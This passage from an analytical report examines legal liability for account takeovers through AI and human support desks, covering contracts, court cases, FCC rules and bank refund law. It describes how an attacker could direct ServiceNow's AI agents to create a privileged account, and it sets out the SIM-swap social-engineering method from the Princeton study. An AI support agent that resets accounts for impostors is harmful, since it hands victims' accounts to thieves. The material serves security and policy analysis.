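All three promised to defend customers against claims that their products infringed a copyright or patent. This promise, called an indemnity, doesn't help a deployer whose agent has sent a reset link to a thief. OpenAI also required customers to cover claims against it arising from the applications they built. A bank that used an OpenAI model to reset passwords might therefore have to pay OpenAI's legal costs if a robbed account holder sued them both.

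The customer also has to set up the identity checks. It connects the agent to its own account system and decides which actions the agent may take. Intercom, another supplier, lets customers link its chat window to their own login system so that the agent can identify the user. But someone who needs account recovery can't log in, so this safeguard is missing where it is most needed.

Large customers can negotiate better terms. Terms.Law, a lawyer's website, notes that for software costing $40,000 a year, a liability cap of twelve months' fees wouldn't cover even one moderate data breach, and recommends asking for a separate, higher cap for breaches. But such a clause might not cover account takeovers. If it applies only when someone steals data from the supplier's systems, the supplier can argue that the thief used a valid password on the customer's own login page.

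A cap based on one year's fees also does not depend on how long the relationship lasts. SecurityInfoWatch points out that companies often renew these contracts many times. Cognizant had run Clorox's help desk for a decade. If annual fees stay the same for ten years, a supplier with this cap will have collected ten times its maximum liability.

### Payment per resolved case

Suppliers used to charge for each human agent who used their software, which makes little sense for a product meant to replace those agents. Intercom launched its AI agent, Fin, in 2023 at $0.99 for each conversation it resolved. Zendesk also began charging per resolution in 2024. Salesforce initially charged $2 per conversation, whatever the result.

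Intercom originally counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped, or left without asking for more help. If the agent handed the customer to a person, Intercom earned nothing. This is a sensible way to pay for answers about opening hours or delivery dates, because a customer who gets a useless answer will usually complain.

Paying a supplier for each resolved request can reward the wrong result in account recovery. A thief who gets into someone else's account leaves satisfied, and the owner, who would have complained, isn't part of the conversation. An honest customer whom the agent turns away may give up, and that silence also counts as success. The supplier could therefore earn the same fee for a proper recovery, a takeover or a lockout, but would lose it by passing a doubtful request to a person, which may be the safest thing to do.

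The earlier example of a million recovery requests, 10,000 of them from thieves, shows the size of this incentive if the supplier earns $1 each time someone regains access.

| | Lenient check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| Owners let in | 970,200 | 891,000 |
| Thieves let in | 2,000 | 200 |
| Supplier's fees | $972,200 | $891,200 |

The strict check costs the supplier $81,000 in fees. If a takeover does $5,000 of harm and a lockout does $50, the strict check would save everyone else about $5 million, but the supplier would still prefer the lenient one.

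A small penalty would lead the supplier to prefer the strict check. Because that check prevents 1,800 takeovers, having to pay the deployer anything over $45 for each takeover would be enough. A deployer could write that into the contract without changing the general cap on liability. The penalty would have to be much larger to make the supplier invest in a better check, and either penalty would work only if the deployer learned about the takeovers and reported them.

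There is no public evidence that any supplier has weakened an identity check to earn more fees. Suppliers also want to keep their customers, and a scandal could cost them far more than $81,000. The more immediate risk is that engineers working to raise the resolution rate will treat every extra question as a defect.

### A $5 million loss under a $300,000 cap

Suppose a deployer pays its supplier $300,000 a year, and thieves use the AI support agent to take over many accounts. The deployer loses $5 million in refunds, repairs and legal costs. If the supplier is entirely at fault but its liability cap of one year's fees holds, it pays $300,000, or 6 percent, and the deployer pays the other $4.7 million.

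How much the cap matters depends on who could have prevented the loss. In the earlier example, we assumed a 40 percent yearly chance of a breach, and that the first $100,000 spent on safeguards would halve that chance. On the same assumptions, a deployer that can install the safeguards itself would spend about $334,000 on them if it bears $4.7 million of the loss, and about $347,000 if it bears all of it. The supplier's $300,000 contribution therefore only slightly weakens the deployer's incentive to invest in safeguards.

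The result is very different if only the supplier can install the safeguards, because the flaw is in software that the deployer can't inspect.

| Supplier's liability | Its spending on safeguards | Yearly chance of a breach | Expected yearly cost to both companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped at $300,000 | $9,500 | 37% | $1.8 million |
| Full $5 million | $347,000 | 8.9% | $0.8 million |

In theory, the two companies could solve this themselves. Accepting full liability would raise the supplier's expected costs by about $675,000 a year in safeguards and payouts. The deployer's expected losses would fall by $1.7 million, so it could pay the supplier for the extra risk and both would be better off, by a combined total of about $1 million a year.

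In practice, a young software company may not have $5 million, which makes its promise to pay partly worthless. The deployer also can't easily tell whether a supplier that charges more is more careful. And the example assumes the deployer bears the whole $5 million loss. If account holders bear nine-tenths of it, the deployer loses only $500,000, and the $300,000 cap covers more than half of that, so the deployer has little reason to pay for a higher cap.

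Clorox had a strong incentive to negotiate good terms because most of the harm from a shutdown would fall on Clorox. A social media company doesn't have that incentive when its users bear the harm. The company and its support supplier can therefore agree on a contract that suits them both but leaves users badly protected.

### One flaw across many deployers

A weakness in one company's help desk endangers that company. A weakness in a widely sold support product endangers everyone who has installed it.

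ServiceNow sells software that many large companies use to handle support requests, including a chatbot called Virtual Agent. In January 2026 it disclosed a severe flaw found by the security firm AppOmni. A stranger who knew only a user's email address could pose as that user without a password or a second factor. If the user was an administrator, the stranger could then direct ServiceNow's AI agents to create a new account with full privileges. At the end of October 2025, within days of AppOmni's report, ServiceNow had fixed the systems it hosts for customers. It said it knew of no attacks. Customers who ran affected versions themselves had to install an update.

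As in the Instagram case, the language model didn't have to break any rules, because the software around it had already accepted the wrong person. But on Instagram the missing check was in the deployer's own code, while ServiceNow's customers had bought a product that already contained the flaw. A customer that used strict 2FA everywhere else would still have been exposed. ServiceNow was clearly the cheapest cost avoider, since one repair protected every customer it hosted.

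Shared flaws also explain why suppliers insist on caps. If a supplier had 1,000 customers that each paid $300,000 a year, a flaw that cost every customer $5 million would cause $5 billion in losses, or almost 17 years of the supplier's revenue. Even with the caps, the supplier could owe $300 million, a full year's revenue. No company of that size could pay the full $5 billion, and some insurers now exclude AI losses from their policies. Full liability would encourage such a supplier to prevent ordinary losses, but once a loss is large enough to bankrupt the supplier, owing more adds no incentive.

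### Whether a company can blame the machine

An employer usually has to pay for harm that its clerks cause at work. Air Canada lost when it tried a version of the argument that a deployer's AI support agent is different because nobody told it to do what it did.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada's policy, stated on another page of the site, did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was simply part of Air Canada's website. It found that the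 airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The Moffatt decision doesn't bind other courts, and its reasoning would only partly help takeover victims. If a company is responsible for what its chatbot says, it should also be responsible for a password reset that the chatbot performs. But Moffatt had used the chatbot and relied on its answer, whereas the owner of a stolen account never spoke to the agent that gave the attacker access. The owner would therefore have to bring a different claim, probably for ordinary negligence.

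California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, puts a similar principle into law. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to both suppliers and deployers. They can still raise other defenses, including that they didn't cause the harm, that it wasn't foreseeable or that someone else was partly at fault.

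AB 316 would therefore have made little difference to Meta, which blamed ordinary code rather than the AI. It also doesn't settle disputes between a supplier and a deployer, since each can still blame the other's mistakes. It mainly prevents both from blaming the AI and leaving the victim with nobody to sue.

### How far the new EU directive reaches

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further in some ways. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. Courts can order manufacturers to disclose evidence. The maker of a defective component, such as an AI model built into a larger product, can be liable too. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

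Two other provisions would help victims of account takeovers. A manufacturer can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, so the twelve-month caps would not apply. It also can't reduce its liability on the grounds that an outsider, such as a hacker, exploited the defect.

The directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It protects only individuals, and it excludes property and data they use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or privacy violations by themselves.

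| Loss from a takeover | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Money moved out of an account | Probably not, as a purely financial loss |
| Private messages read by a thief | No, as a violation of privacy |
| Family photographs deleted by a thief | Yes, if a defect in the product caused the loss |
| A shop owner's deleted product photographs | No, if used only for work |
| Severe depression after a takeover | Possibly, if a doctor recognizes the condition |
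| Time spent recovering the account | Probably not by itself |

Deleted photographs may be worth little in court if the owner has copies or the service can restore them. It is also unclear whether a support tool that a company builds and runs for its own customers is a product or part of a service that the directive doesn't cover. European victims will usually do better under the GDPR, which compensates people for distress.

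In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability, which would have made it easier to sue for negligence when an AI system caused harm.

### Federal proposals in the United States

Members of Congress have proposed moving liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue the developer of a defective AI system under federal law. Its definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury, so it would cover many losses that the European directive leaves out. A deployer would be liable mainly if it had substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it.

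The bill would also stop developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with deployers. That could make a twelve-month cap unenforceable in a case like the $5 million example. It would help less in the Instagram case, because Meta both developed and deployed that tool and blames a fault outside the AI system. A court would first have to decide whether the code that sent the reset links was part of the AI product.

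The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits if they published information about how their systems work and where they fail. It concerns systems used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, so it wouldn't cover a support agent that resets passwords. Either bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027.

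Another dispute is whether federal law should override state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so in March 2026 the White House published recommendations for Congress. They include barring states from penalizing AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models.

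The wording of such a rule would matter greatly in account takeover cases. A thief is a third party and a takeover is unlawful, so a supplier could argue that the rule protected it even if its own product had a serious flaw. AB 316 would be vulnerable to a broad override because it deals specifically with AI. Ordinary contract and negligence law, which Clorox is using against Cognizant, applies to everyone and would be more likely to survive.

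### Supplier or deployer

The argument for supplier liability is strongest for flaws like ServiceNow's. A supplier can find a flaw once and fix it for everyone, whereas each customer would have to test the same product separately. Small customers can't do that testing at all. A florist who installs a ready-made support agent has no security staff and no power to negotiate the contract.

*HR Software Loophole* (2026), a law article about the software employers use to manage staff, proposes reforms that could be adapted to support agents. Courts would refuse to enforce liability caps in cases of gross negligence or where a cap conflicts with public policy. Companies sued under certain employment laws could bring the software supplier into the case and make it pay a share. The article also proposes relaxing the economic loss doctrine, a rule that often prevents people from suing for negligence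 over purely financial losses.

That last reform could matter a great deal to account holders. They have no contract with the supplier, and their losses are often financial, so under the usual rule they may have no claim against it.

There is also a strong argument for leaving liability with the deployer. The deployer decides whether the agent may change an email address or only explain how to do so. It knows whether the accounts hold savings or only forum posts, and it controls the account system, where OWASP recommends putting the final check. A supplier that had to pay for every takeover would need to inspect each customer's setup or charge careful customers for the mistakes of careless ones. Small suppliers might leave the market, and those that remain might refuse to sell account recovery.

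The deployer is also easier for victims to find. Someone who loses an Instagram account knows that Instagram is responsible for it, but may never learn who supplied the chatbot or the model behind it. If victims had to identify the company at fault before making a claim, two large companies could spend years blaming each other, as Clorox and Cognizant have.

The better rule is to let victims claim from the deployer in every case and let the deployer recover the money from the supplier when the supplier's product was at fault. The deployer would then have a reason to limit what the agent can do, and the supplier would have a reason to test its software. This works only if the deployer can recover more than a year's fees. Liability caps could remain for ordinary mistakes, where they keep prices down and small suppliers in business, but a supplier that ships a support agent with no working identity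 check shouldn't be protected by a cap.

A deployer that pays for a loss first has a reason to pursue its supplier. Clorox sued Cognizant after losing hundreds of millions of dollars of its own. It might not have sued if its customers had suffered most of the loss.

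## Mobile carriers and SIM swaps

When a mobile carrier's support staff give a thief control of a customer's phone number, the customer may lose money held at a bank or cryptocurrency exchange. That bank or exchange may have no contract with the carrier, whereas Clorox had a contract with the company whose clerks let its attacker in.

A SIM is the chip that links a phone to a number. When a customer loses a phone, the carrier can move the number to a new SIM. In a SIM swap, a thief gets the number moved to a SIM in their own phone by posing as the customer or bribing a clerk. The customer's phone loses service. The thief then requests a password reset from the customer's email provider or exchange, and the reset code arrives on the thief's phone. A texted login code can't stop someone who controls the number, although it would probably have stopped the Instagram thieves.

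The carrier's support desk is part of account recovery at every company that sends codes by text, although those companies don't pay the carrier to guard their accounts. *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (Lee, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) calls this "scope creep" and concludes that carriers hadn't adequately allowed for it.

### Fifty calls to five carriers

The Princeton researchers tested five American carriers between May and July 2019. They opened ten prepaid accounts with each carrier, used each account for at least a week, and had research assistants phone customer service. The callers said that their SIM seemed faulty and that they had a new one to try. They knew only the victim's name and phone number, which a thief could find with little effort. When they couldn't answer a question, they said they had forgotten the answer or gave a wrong one.

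| Carrier | Successful swaps out of 10 | Proof the clerk accepted |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | Last payment (8), recent calls (2) |
| T-Mobile | 10 | Recent calls (10) |
| Verizon | 10 | Recent calls (9), last payment (1) |
| Tracfone | 6 | None (6) |
| US Mobile | 3 | None (3) |

Both kinds of proof, recent payments and recent calls, are easy to fake. Anyone could buy a refill card in a shop and add it to someone else's account without logging in, then give the date and amount as the "last payment". A thief could also trick the victim into calling a number, then give that number as one recently dialed. On four calls, clerks instead accepted details of incoming calls, which a thief can create by phoning the victim.

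One correct answer was enough, even after several wrong ones. Some clerks also gave hints. One at AT&T revealed the month of the last payment and told the caller whether each guess at the day was closer. *Security policy audits* (2022), the researchers' later account of the work, describes clerks who forgot to ask for any proof and others who went ahead after the caller had failed to provide it.

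The carriers' policies allowed more of the swaps than the clerks' lapses did. In 30 of the 39 successful swaps, the clerk asked for and received proof that the carrier accepted. In the other nine, all at the two smaller carriers, the clerk made the swap without valid proof.

The study covered only prepaid accounts, which made up 21 percent of American wireless connections at the time, or about 77 million. The team also tried one postpaid account at each of the three big carriers and found tentative signs of stricter checks. Prepaid plans need no credit check and appeal to people with low incomes, so the researchers suspected that poorer customers faced the greater risk. When the team phoned all five carriers in September 2019 to ask for extra protection on a prepaid account, none offered any.

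Lee and colleagues then examined 145 websites that used texted codes. At 17 of them, a stolen phone number alone was enough to take over an account, because the site would text both the password reset and the second login code to it. Thirteen of the 17 recommended that arrangement or set it up by default. Each of the 17 sites could have protected its users by choosing a different reset method, so the carriers weren't the only companies able to prevent the losses.

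The success rates are seven years old, so they shouldn't be read as current. In July 2019, the researchers told the carriers what they had found. By January 2020, T-Mobile had stopped using call records as proof of identity.

### Terpin v. AT&T

Michael Terpin, a cryptocurrency investor, had already been the victim of one SIM swap when he met an AT&T representative in 2017. AT&T replaced the four-digit code on his account with a six-digit one and put a prominent fraud warning in his file.

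In January 2018 a teenager named Ellis Pinsky bribed Jahmil Smith, who worked for an authorized AT&T retailer in Connecticut. According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Michael Terpin v. AT&T Mobility, LLC* (2025), Smith bypassed the code on Terpin's account, moved Terpin's phone number and falsely noted that he had verified Terpin's identity. Pinsky had password resets texted to the number and got into Terpin's Microsoft cloud storage. In its trash folder he found a text file with the credentials for Terpin's digital wallets. Terpin says the stolen cryptocurrency was worth $24 million.

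Terpin sued AT&T that August, and most of his claims failed. In 2024 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, agreed that AT&T's contract barred his claim for the stolen money and that the economic loss doctrine barred his negligence claims. The court let him pursue only a claim under Section 222 of the Federal Communications Act, which requires carriers to protect information about how customers use their service. Terpin's lawyer told Courthouse News that the ruling let him seek at least $45 million, including interest and legal fees.

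AT&T then argued that the theft was too remote from the SIM swap for the carrier to be responsible. It listed the events that had to happen in between, including several mistakes by Terpin. He hadn't turned on two-factor authentication for his Gmail account, and he had pasted his wallet passwords into an unprotected file. Dilendorf's *Terpin v. AT&T*, a law firm's summary of the case, quotes his admission that without that file "he wouldn't have suffered any crypto loss."

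In July 2025 Judge Otis Wright ruled that a jury could reasonably decide this question either way. AT&T knew Terpin was at risk because he had reported the first swap. It had also warned its customers and staff that a SIM swap could lead to theft.

Wright did accept AT&T's other defense, that it wasn't liable for Smith's actions because he took a bribe purely for himself. A carrier is liable for what an employee does only if the employee was trying, at least in part, to serve the company. It can therefore be liable for an honest but careless clerk and not for a corrupt one, although a system that refused to move a number without the customer's code would stop both. Wright reduced this problem by letting Terpin pursue AT&T for its own failure to take reasonable precautions, including preventing employees from bypassing the checks.

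He set the trial for March 3, 2026. No verdict or settlement appears to have been reported by early December, almost nine years after the theft.

### Whether carriers should insure other companies' accounts

EPIC (2023), a privacy organization, argued to the Ninth Circuit that carriers are the "least cost avoiders" because customers can do very little to prevent a SIM swap. CTIA (2023), the carriers' trade association, replied that an unauthorized swap discloses no information that Section 222 protects. It also warned that reading the law broadly could make carriers insurers against crimes committed through other companies' services.

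CTIA has a point about price. A $24 million loss equals a year of payments from 40,000 customers at $50 a month, and the carrier can't tell which customers use texted codes to protect fortunes. But the carrier doesn't need to know that to insist on a PIN, which costs the same whether the customer owns $24 million in cryptocurrency or none.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the carriers, wrote that holding wireless providers alone responsible "would be inequitable", but that customers could still use any existing legal remedy. Holding carriers alone responsible does seem unfair when a website lets someone into an account just because they control its phone number, since the website could also have prevented the loss.

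Other companies that lose money because of a SIM swap may find it hard to recover it from the carrier. Wright reasoned that AT&T owed its duty to Terpin as a customer, and that if the theft had left him unable to pay his creditors, they couldn't have sued AT&T under the same law. A bank or exchange that refunds a robbed customer might face the same objection unless it can take over the customer's claim.

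### The $33 million award against T-Mobile

Josh Jones, a technology entrepreneur, had an eight-digit PIN on his T-Mobile account when a 17-year-old Canadian and an accomplice took over his number in February 2020. They stole more than 1,500 bitcoin and about 60,000 bitcoin cash, a related currency. TmoNews' *T-Mobile Ordered to Pay $33M After SIM Swap Hack* values the stolen coins at $38 million on the day of the theft. The Daily Journal's *Greenberg Glusker secures $33M award from T-Mobile in SIM swap* (2025) puts his loss at $165 million, which probably reflects bitcoin's later price.

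Jones took his claim to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge. After a 12-day hearing, the arbitrator found that T-Mobile had violated the Federal Communications Act and awarded him $33 million. More than $6.5 million of this was for legal fees, interest and costs, according to the news site Coinlive, and T-Mobile has paid in full. The remaining $26.5 million or so is about 70 percent of what the cryptocurrency was worth when the thieves took it. Commsrisk, a telecom trade site, reports that this is believed to be the largest publicly known award for a SIM swap.

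The award was final in late 2023, but the public didn't learn of it until March 2025, when Jones's lawyers, Greenberg Glusker (2025), announced it after petitioning a Los Angeles court to confirm it. T-Mobile had already paid, so the petition served mainly to make the case public. T-Mobile tried to keep parts of the record sealed, and the court was still considering such requests in August 2025. The judgment became public later that year, according to PhoneArena's *A court document T-Mobile didn't want customers to see*.

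Without the petition, the case might have stayed secret. The big carriers' standard terms send most disputes to individual arbitration and rule out class actions. One arbitrator's decision doesn't bind another. Victims who have to prove that a carrier's checks were weak usually can't see what earlier victims found, so each pays to repeat much of the same investigation.

It is also hard to tell how much SIM swaps cost the carriers. Dilendorf (2026), in *SIM Swap Attorney on Verizon v. FCC & Crypto Losses (2026)*, mentions more than 130 arbitrations over cybercrime, including SIM-swap cases against all three big carriers. This is a lawyer's advertisement, and it doesn't give the number of SIM-swap cases or their results. If many of them ended in payments, the carriers have had a stronger reason to improve their checks than the public cases suggest. But keeping payments secret discourages other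 victims from claiming and prevents other companies from learning how much a weak check can cost.

### Why only large losses lead to claims

Terpin and Jones each lost tens of millions of dollars. In 2024 the FBI's complaint center received 982 SIM-swap complaints with total losses of about $26 million, an average of roughly $26,000 each.

Suppose that bringing a claim costs $150,000 in lawyers and expert witnesses and has an even chance of success. If the customer could never recover those costs, the claim would be worth bringing only for a loss above $300,000. The Federal Communications Act lets a winning customer recover legal fees, which lowers the threshold to $150,000 if the award covers all the costs. That is still almost six times the average reported loss. The costs and the chance of success are guesses, but a hearing like Jones's would be impractical for the average victim.

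Victims of cryptocurrency theft also have fewer other ways to recover their money. Nobody can reverse the transfer, and there is no bank to refund the loss. The thieves may be teenagers or may have spent the money. A California court ordered Nicholas Truglia, another participant in the theft from Terpin, to pay him $75.8 million, according to CoinGeek's *Michael Terpin awarded $75 million in crypto hack case*. But a victim can collect only what the thief is able to pay, whereas a carrier can pay in full.

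This pattern may distort carriers' precautions. If only wealthy customers make claims, a carrier can reduce its costs by protecting customers it knows are targets, as AT&T tried to do with Terpin's longer code. The prepaid customers in the Princeton study would benefit only from measures that cover everyone.

### The FCC's 2023 rule

Older FCC rules prohibited carriers from using easily found personal details to verify someone who asked for a list of recent calls, but the ban did not extend to SIM swap requests. Tracfone and US Mobile still accepted such details as proof of identity for SIM swaps.

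In November 2023 the FCC adopted a rule aimed at SIM swaps. It requires carriers to check identity securely before they move a number to a new device or another carrier, and to notify customers immediately of any such request (FCC, 2023). The timing matters because a text sent after the number has moved goes to the thief. Carriers must also investigate reports promptly, give victims documentation and train employees to recognize this kind of fraud, according to the National Law Review.

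The rule took effect on January 8, 2024, but the FCC delayed several parts indefinitely because they involved collecting information, which required a separate government review. Carriers were supposed to comply with the rest by July 8. In June, trade associations asked the FCC to postpone all the deadlines until March 10, 2025, or until the review was over. The FCC granted part of the request and rejected the rest, according to American Legal Blogger's *FCC Grants Partial Waiver of SIM Swap, Port-Out Fraud Compliance Deadlines* (2024). Commsrisk blamed the delay on slow officials who had been warning companies that the public urgently needed protection.

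The FCC said it would announce a date for the postponed parts. It is unclear whether the agency has done so, and therefore how much of the rule carriers now have to follow.

EPIC had urged the commission not to delay and to make carriers report fraud cases. Regular reports would have shown whether the rule worked. Without them, the best available evidence is the FBI's count of complaints.

| Year | SIM-swap complaints to the FBI | Reported losses |
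|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 (total) | 320 | $12 million |
| 2021 | 1,611 | $68 million |
| 2022 | 2,026 | $73 million |
| 2023 | 1,075 | $49 million |
| 2024 | 982 | $26 million |

SIM-swap complaints fell by 47 percent in 2023, before carriers had to comply with any of the FCC's new requirements. In 2025 there were 971, almost the same as the year before. So the rule can't have caused most of the decline, unless carriers tightened their checks early in anticipation. They had reason to expect a rule from September 2021, when the FCC began work on it. Thieves may also have lost interest when cryptocurrency prices collapsed in 2022, or switched to other methods.

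The FBI's early figures are also far too low. Terpin and Jones together lost about $62 million in 2018 and 2020, five times the total the FBI recorded for 2018 through 2020.

### What changed the carriers' conduct

The Princeton researchers brought about the clearest change. Within six months of hearing from them, T-Mobile stopped accepting call records as proof of identity, without waiting for a court or regulator. The study then helped bring about the federal rule, which cites it more than 50 times, according to Lee and colleagues. When the FCC began work on the rule, its acting chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, said the study had found that four out of five SIM-swap attempts in the United States succeeded. That simple, embarrassing figure may have been more persuasive than a careful one, but it overstated the result, because the researchers had tested 50 prepaid accounts rather than a sample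 of real attacks.

Lawsuits have mostly resulted in payments. T-Mobile's payment covered a large part of Jones's loss, but there is no public evidence that it changed how the company checks callers. The threat of similar awards may have prompted some undisclosed changes, though the fall in complaints fits several other explanations equally well.

The FCC's rule has the widest reach, since it covers customers who would never sue, but its effect is the hardest to see. Law360's *Justices Back FCC's Power To Impose Fines* reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the commission's authority to impose fines, in a dispute over nearly $200 million in penalties against the three big carriers. Those fines were for failing to protect customers' location data, not for SIM swaps, but they rested on the same duty that Terpin invokes. According to Dilendorf, when the FCC fined Verizon, it faulted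 the company for relying on contracts and on consent records that its vendors had created and nobody had verified. A carrier that leaves identity checks to an independent shop or a software supplier could face the same criticism.

### If an AI support agent handled the calls

An AI support agent would remove some of the weaknesses the researchers found. It wouldn't accept a bribe, and it would be less likely than a tired clerk to forget to ask for proof. But the policies were a bigger problem than forgetting. An agent that followed the big carriers' 2019 policies perfectly would have approved all 30 swaps in which the caller supplied the proof those policies accepted, and could have done so for many thieves at once.

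Lee and colleagues noted that some clerks had completed swaps without authenticating the caller, so the carriers' account systems didn't enforce the check. This is the same weakness as in the Instagram case, and a PIN check built into the account system would fix it whether a clerk or an AI agent answered the phone. The researchers also recommended hiding account details from clerks until the caller has passed the check. A language model that hasn't received the billing address can't give a caller hints about it.

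An AI agent would also weaken one of the carriers' defenses. AT&T avoided responsibility for Smith's actions because he acted for his own benefit, and a language model has no such personal interest. If an AI agent transferred a customer's number to a thief, a court would probably treat the mistake as the carrier's own, as the tribunal did with the Air Canada chatbot's mistake.

Victims may have less legal recourse when the support agent belongs to an email provider rather than a mobile carrier. Amft and colleagues found that an inbox, much like a phone number, can be used to get into other accounts. But Section 222 covers only telecom carriers. Terpin could still rely on that law after losing his contract and negligence claims, whereas someone robbed through a carelessly reset email account might have no claim left.

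## Refunds for stolen bank funds in the United States and Britain

When a thief takes money from a consumer's bank account, US federal law usually requires the bank to refund most or all of it, even if the customer was careless. A bank therefore has a direct reason to keep thieves out, which an email provider or a social media company may lack. The best-known test of whether making the firm pay improves security comes from the 1980s and early 1990s, when American and British banks worked under nearly opposite rules for disputed cash-machine withdrawals.

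### The cash-machine disputes

Dorothy Judd, a Citibank customer in New York, denied making several withdrawals charged to her account. Citibank replied that its systems could not be wrong. Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security* recounts that a judge rejected this defense in 1980 because it placed "an unmeetable burden of proof" on her. Congress had passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA) in 1978, which puts the burden of proof on the bank. According to Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), American banks must refund every disputed withdrawal unless they can prove that the customer committed fraud.

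When customers complained, British banks told them that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. Munden, a police constable, came home from a holiday to find six withdrawals, totaling £460, that he did not recall making. When he complained, his bank had him prosecuted for attempted deception. The trial revealed that the bank had no security management function and had not investigated 150 to 200 other disputed transactions. The court still convicted Munden, but he later won on appeal.

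In June 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million cash-machine transactions made each day. A lawsuit then pushed the estimate up in stages to 1 in 34,000, about 44 times the minister's figure. Anderson guessed that the rate was 1 in 10,000. At that rate, someone who used a machine weekly for 50 years would have about a one-in-four chance of a problem.

British bankers predicted that automatic refunds would bring a huge number of false claims. Refunds did lead to false claims in the United States, but banks could afford them. These claims cost the average bank about $15,000 a year, or about $150 million across the roughly 10,000 American banks in the card networks.

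### How strong the comparison is

The claim that American banks spent less on security is based largely on one device, the hardware security module. This protected computer handles PINs so that the bank's own programmers never see them. British banks used these modules, while most American banks encrypted PINs in ordinary software. Anderson concluded that British banks wanted the modules as evidence to cite when they fought customers' claims, whereas American banks would gain only the security and generally didn't think it worth the price. American banks did pay for cameras at cash machines in riskier cities such as New York and Los Angeles, and Anderson doesn't compare the two countries' full security budgets.

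The evidence on fraud is weaker. Anderson wrote in 2001 that American banks had suffered much less fraud than British ones, but his source was the 1993 survey, which explains how thieves and bank staff stole money and doesn't compare losses in the two countries. The security economist Tyler Moore, in *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*, describes British losses as higher per person but doesn't give totals either. Anderson had worked as an expert for British customers suing their banks, which gave him access to evidence the banks had kept quiet but probably drew his attention to the worst cases.

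The survey is more convincing on how denying refunds made British security worse. Branch staff turned complainants away, so banks had no central record of complaints and could not spot patterns. Dishonest employees knew they were unlikely to be caught. Their thefts often appeared as withdrawals from machines near the victim's home, which banks took as proof that the customer had been careless with the card.

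British law has since moved much closer to the American rule. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. The customer pays at most £35 unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

### Fraud that banks refund and fraud that they don't

Moore looks for the same effect in recent FBI complaints, dividing crimes by whether banks and other intermediaries usually have to cover the loss.

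| Who usually bears the loss | Reported losses, 2021 | Reported losses, 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and other intermediaries | $915 million | $628 million | −31% |
| Victims | $6.7 billion | $11.5 billion | +72% |

Moore argues that banks control fraud well when they have to pay for it, and that criminals move to crimes that banks don't have to pay for. But people who get their money back have little reason to report the fraud to the FBI. The FBI recorded $174 million in card and check fraud for 2023, whereas *Controlling Security Risk and Fraud in Payment Systems* (2014) puts the direct cost of fraud on cards and electronic bank transfers at $6.1 billion for 2012. The years and categories differ, but a 35-fold gap suggests that the FBI misses most of the fraud that banks refund.

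The trend is better evidence than the totals because the same bias affects every year. But investment scams account for about 65 percent of the increase in the victims' row, and they may have grown as much because of cryptocurrency and better scripts as because of the rules on refunds.

### Regulation E

The detailed American rules are in Regulation E, which implements the EFTA. It covers accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so it does not cover a shop's business account.

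In the United States, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the customer makes it without the customer's authority and the customer gets no benefit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* include transfers by thieves who hacked another company for the login details or tricked the customer into revealing them. The definition excludes the customer's own fraud, transfers by someone to whom the customer willingly gave the card or password, and payments the customer was tricked into making. Britain covers this last group under a separate rule.

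The Federal Reserve guide *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) sets out three tiers of liability for a lost or stolen "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of getting into the account.

| When the customer reports the theft | The most the customer can owe |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that the device is missing | $50 |
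| Later, but within 60 days after the bank sends the first statement showing the theft | $500 |
| After those 60 days | The amount above, plus whatever the thief takes between the end of the 60 days and the report |

The bank can charge for the later thefts only if it proves that a prompt report would have prevented them. Benton gives the example of a customer who learns on Monday that a card is gone and reports it on Friday. If the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, the customer owes $500. If the thief takes $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, the customer owes $150, because a prompt report could have prevented only the $100 theft.

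Careless customers get the same protection. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, even writing the PIN on the card doesn't increase what they owe. A bank therefore couldn't reduce a customer's refund for leaving two-factor authentication off. It also can't use its terms of service to raise the limits on what customers owe.

The bank has deadlines too. It must begin investigating promptly, without waiting for paperwork from the customer. If it hasn't finished within ten business days, it generally has to credit the disputed money provisionally while it continues investigating, usually for up to 45 days. Once it confirms an error, it has one business day to correct it. According to the text of the law published by Justia, a customer can win triple damages if the bank knowingly rejects a valid claim. A bank that loses must also pay the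 customer's reasonable legal fees, so a lawyer may take a claim that would otherwise be too small.

### When the bank's own agent gives out the password

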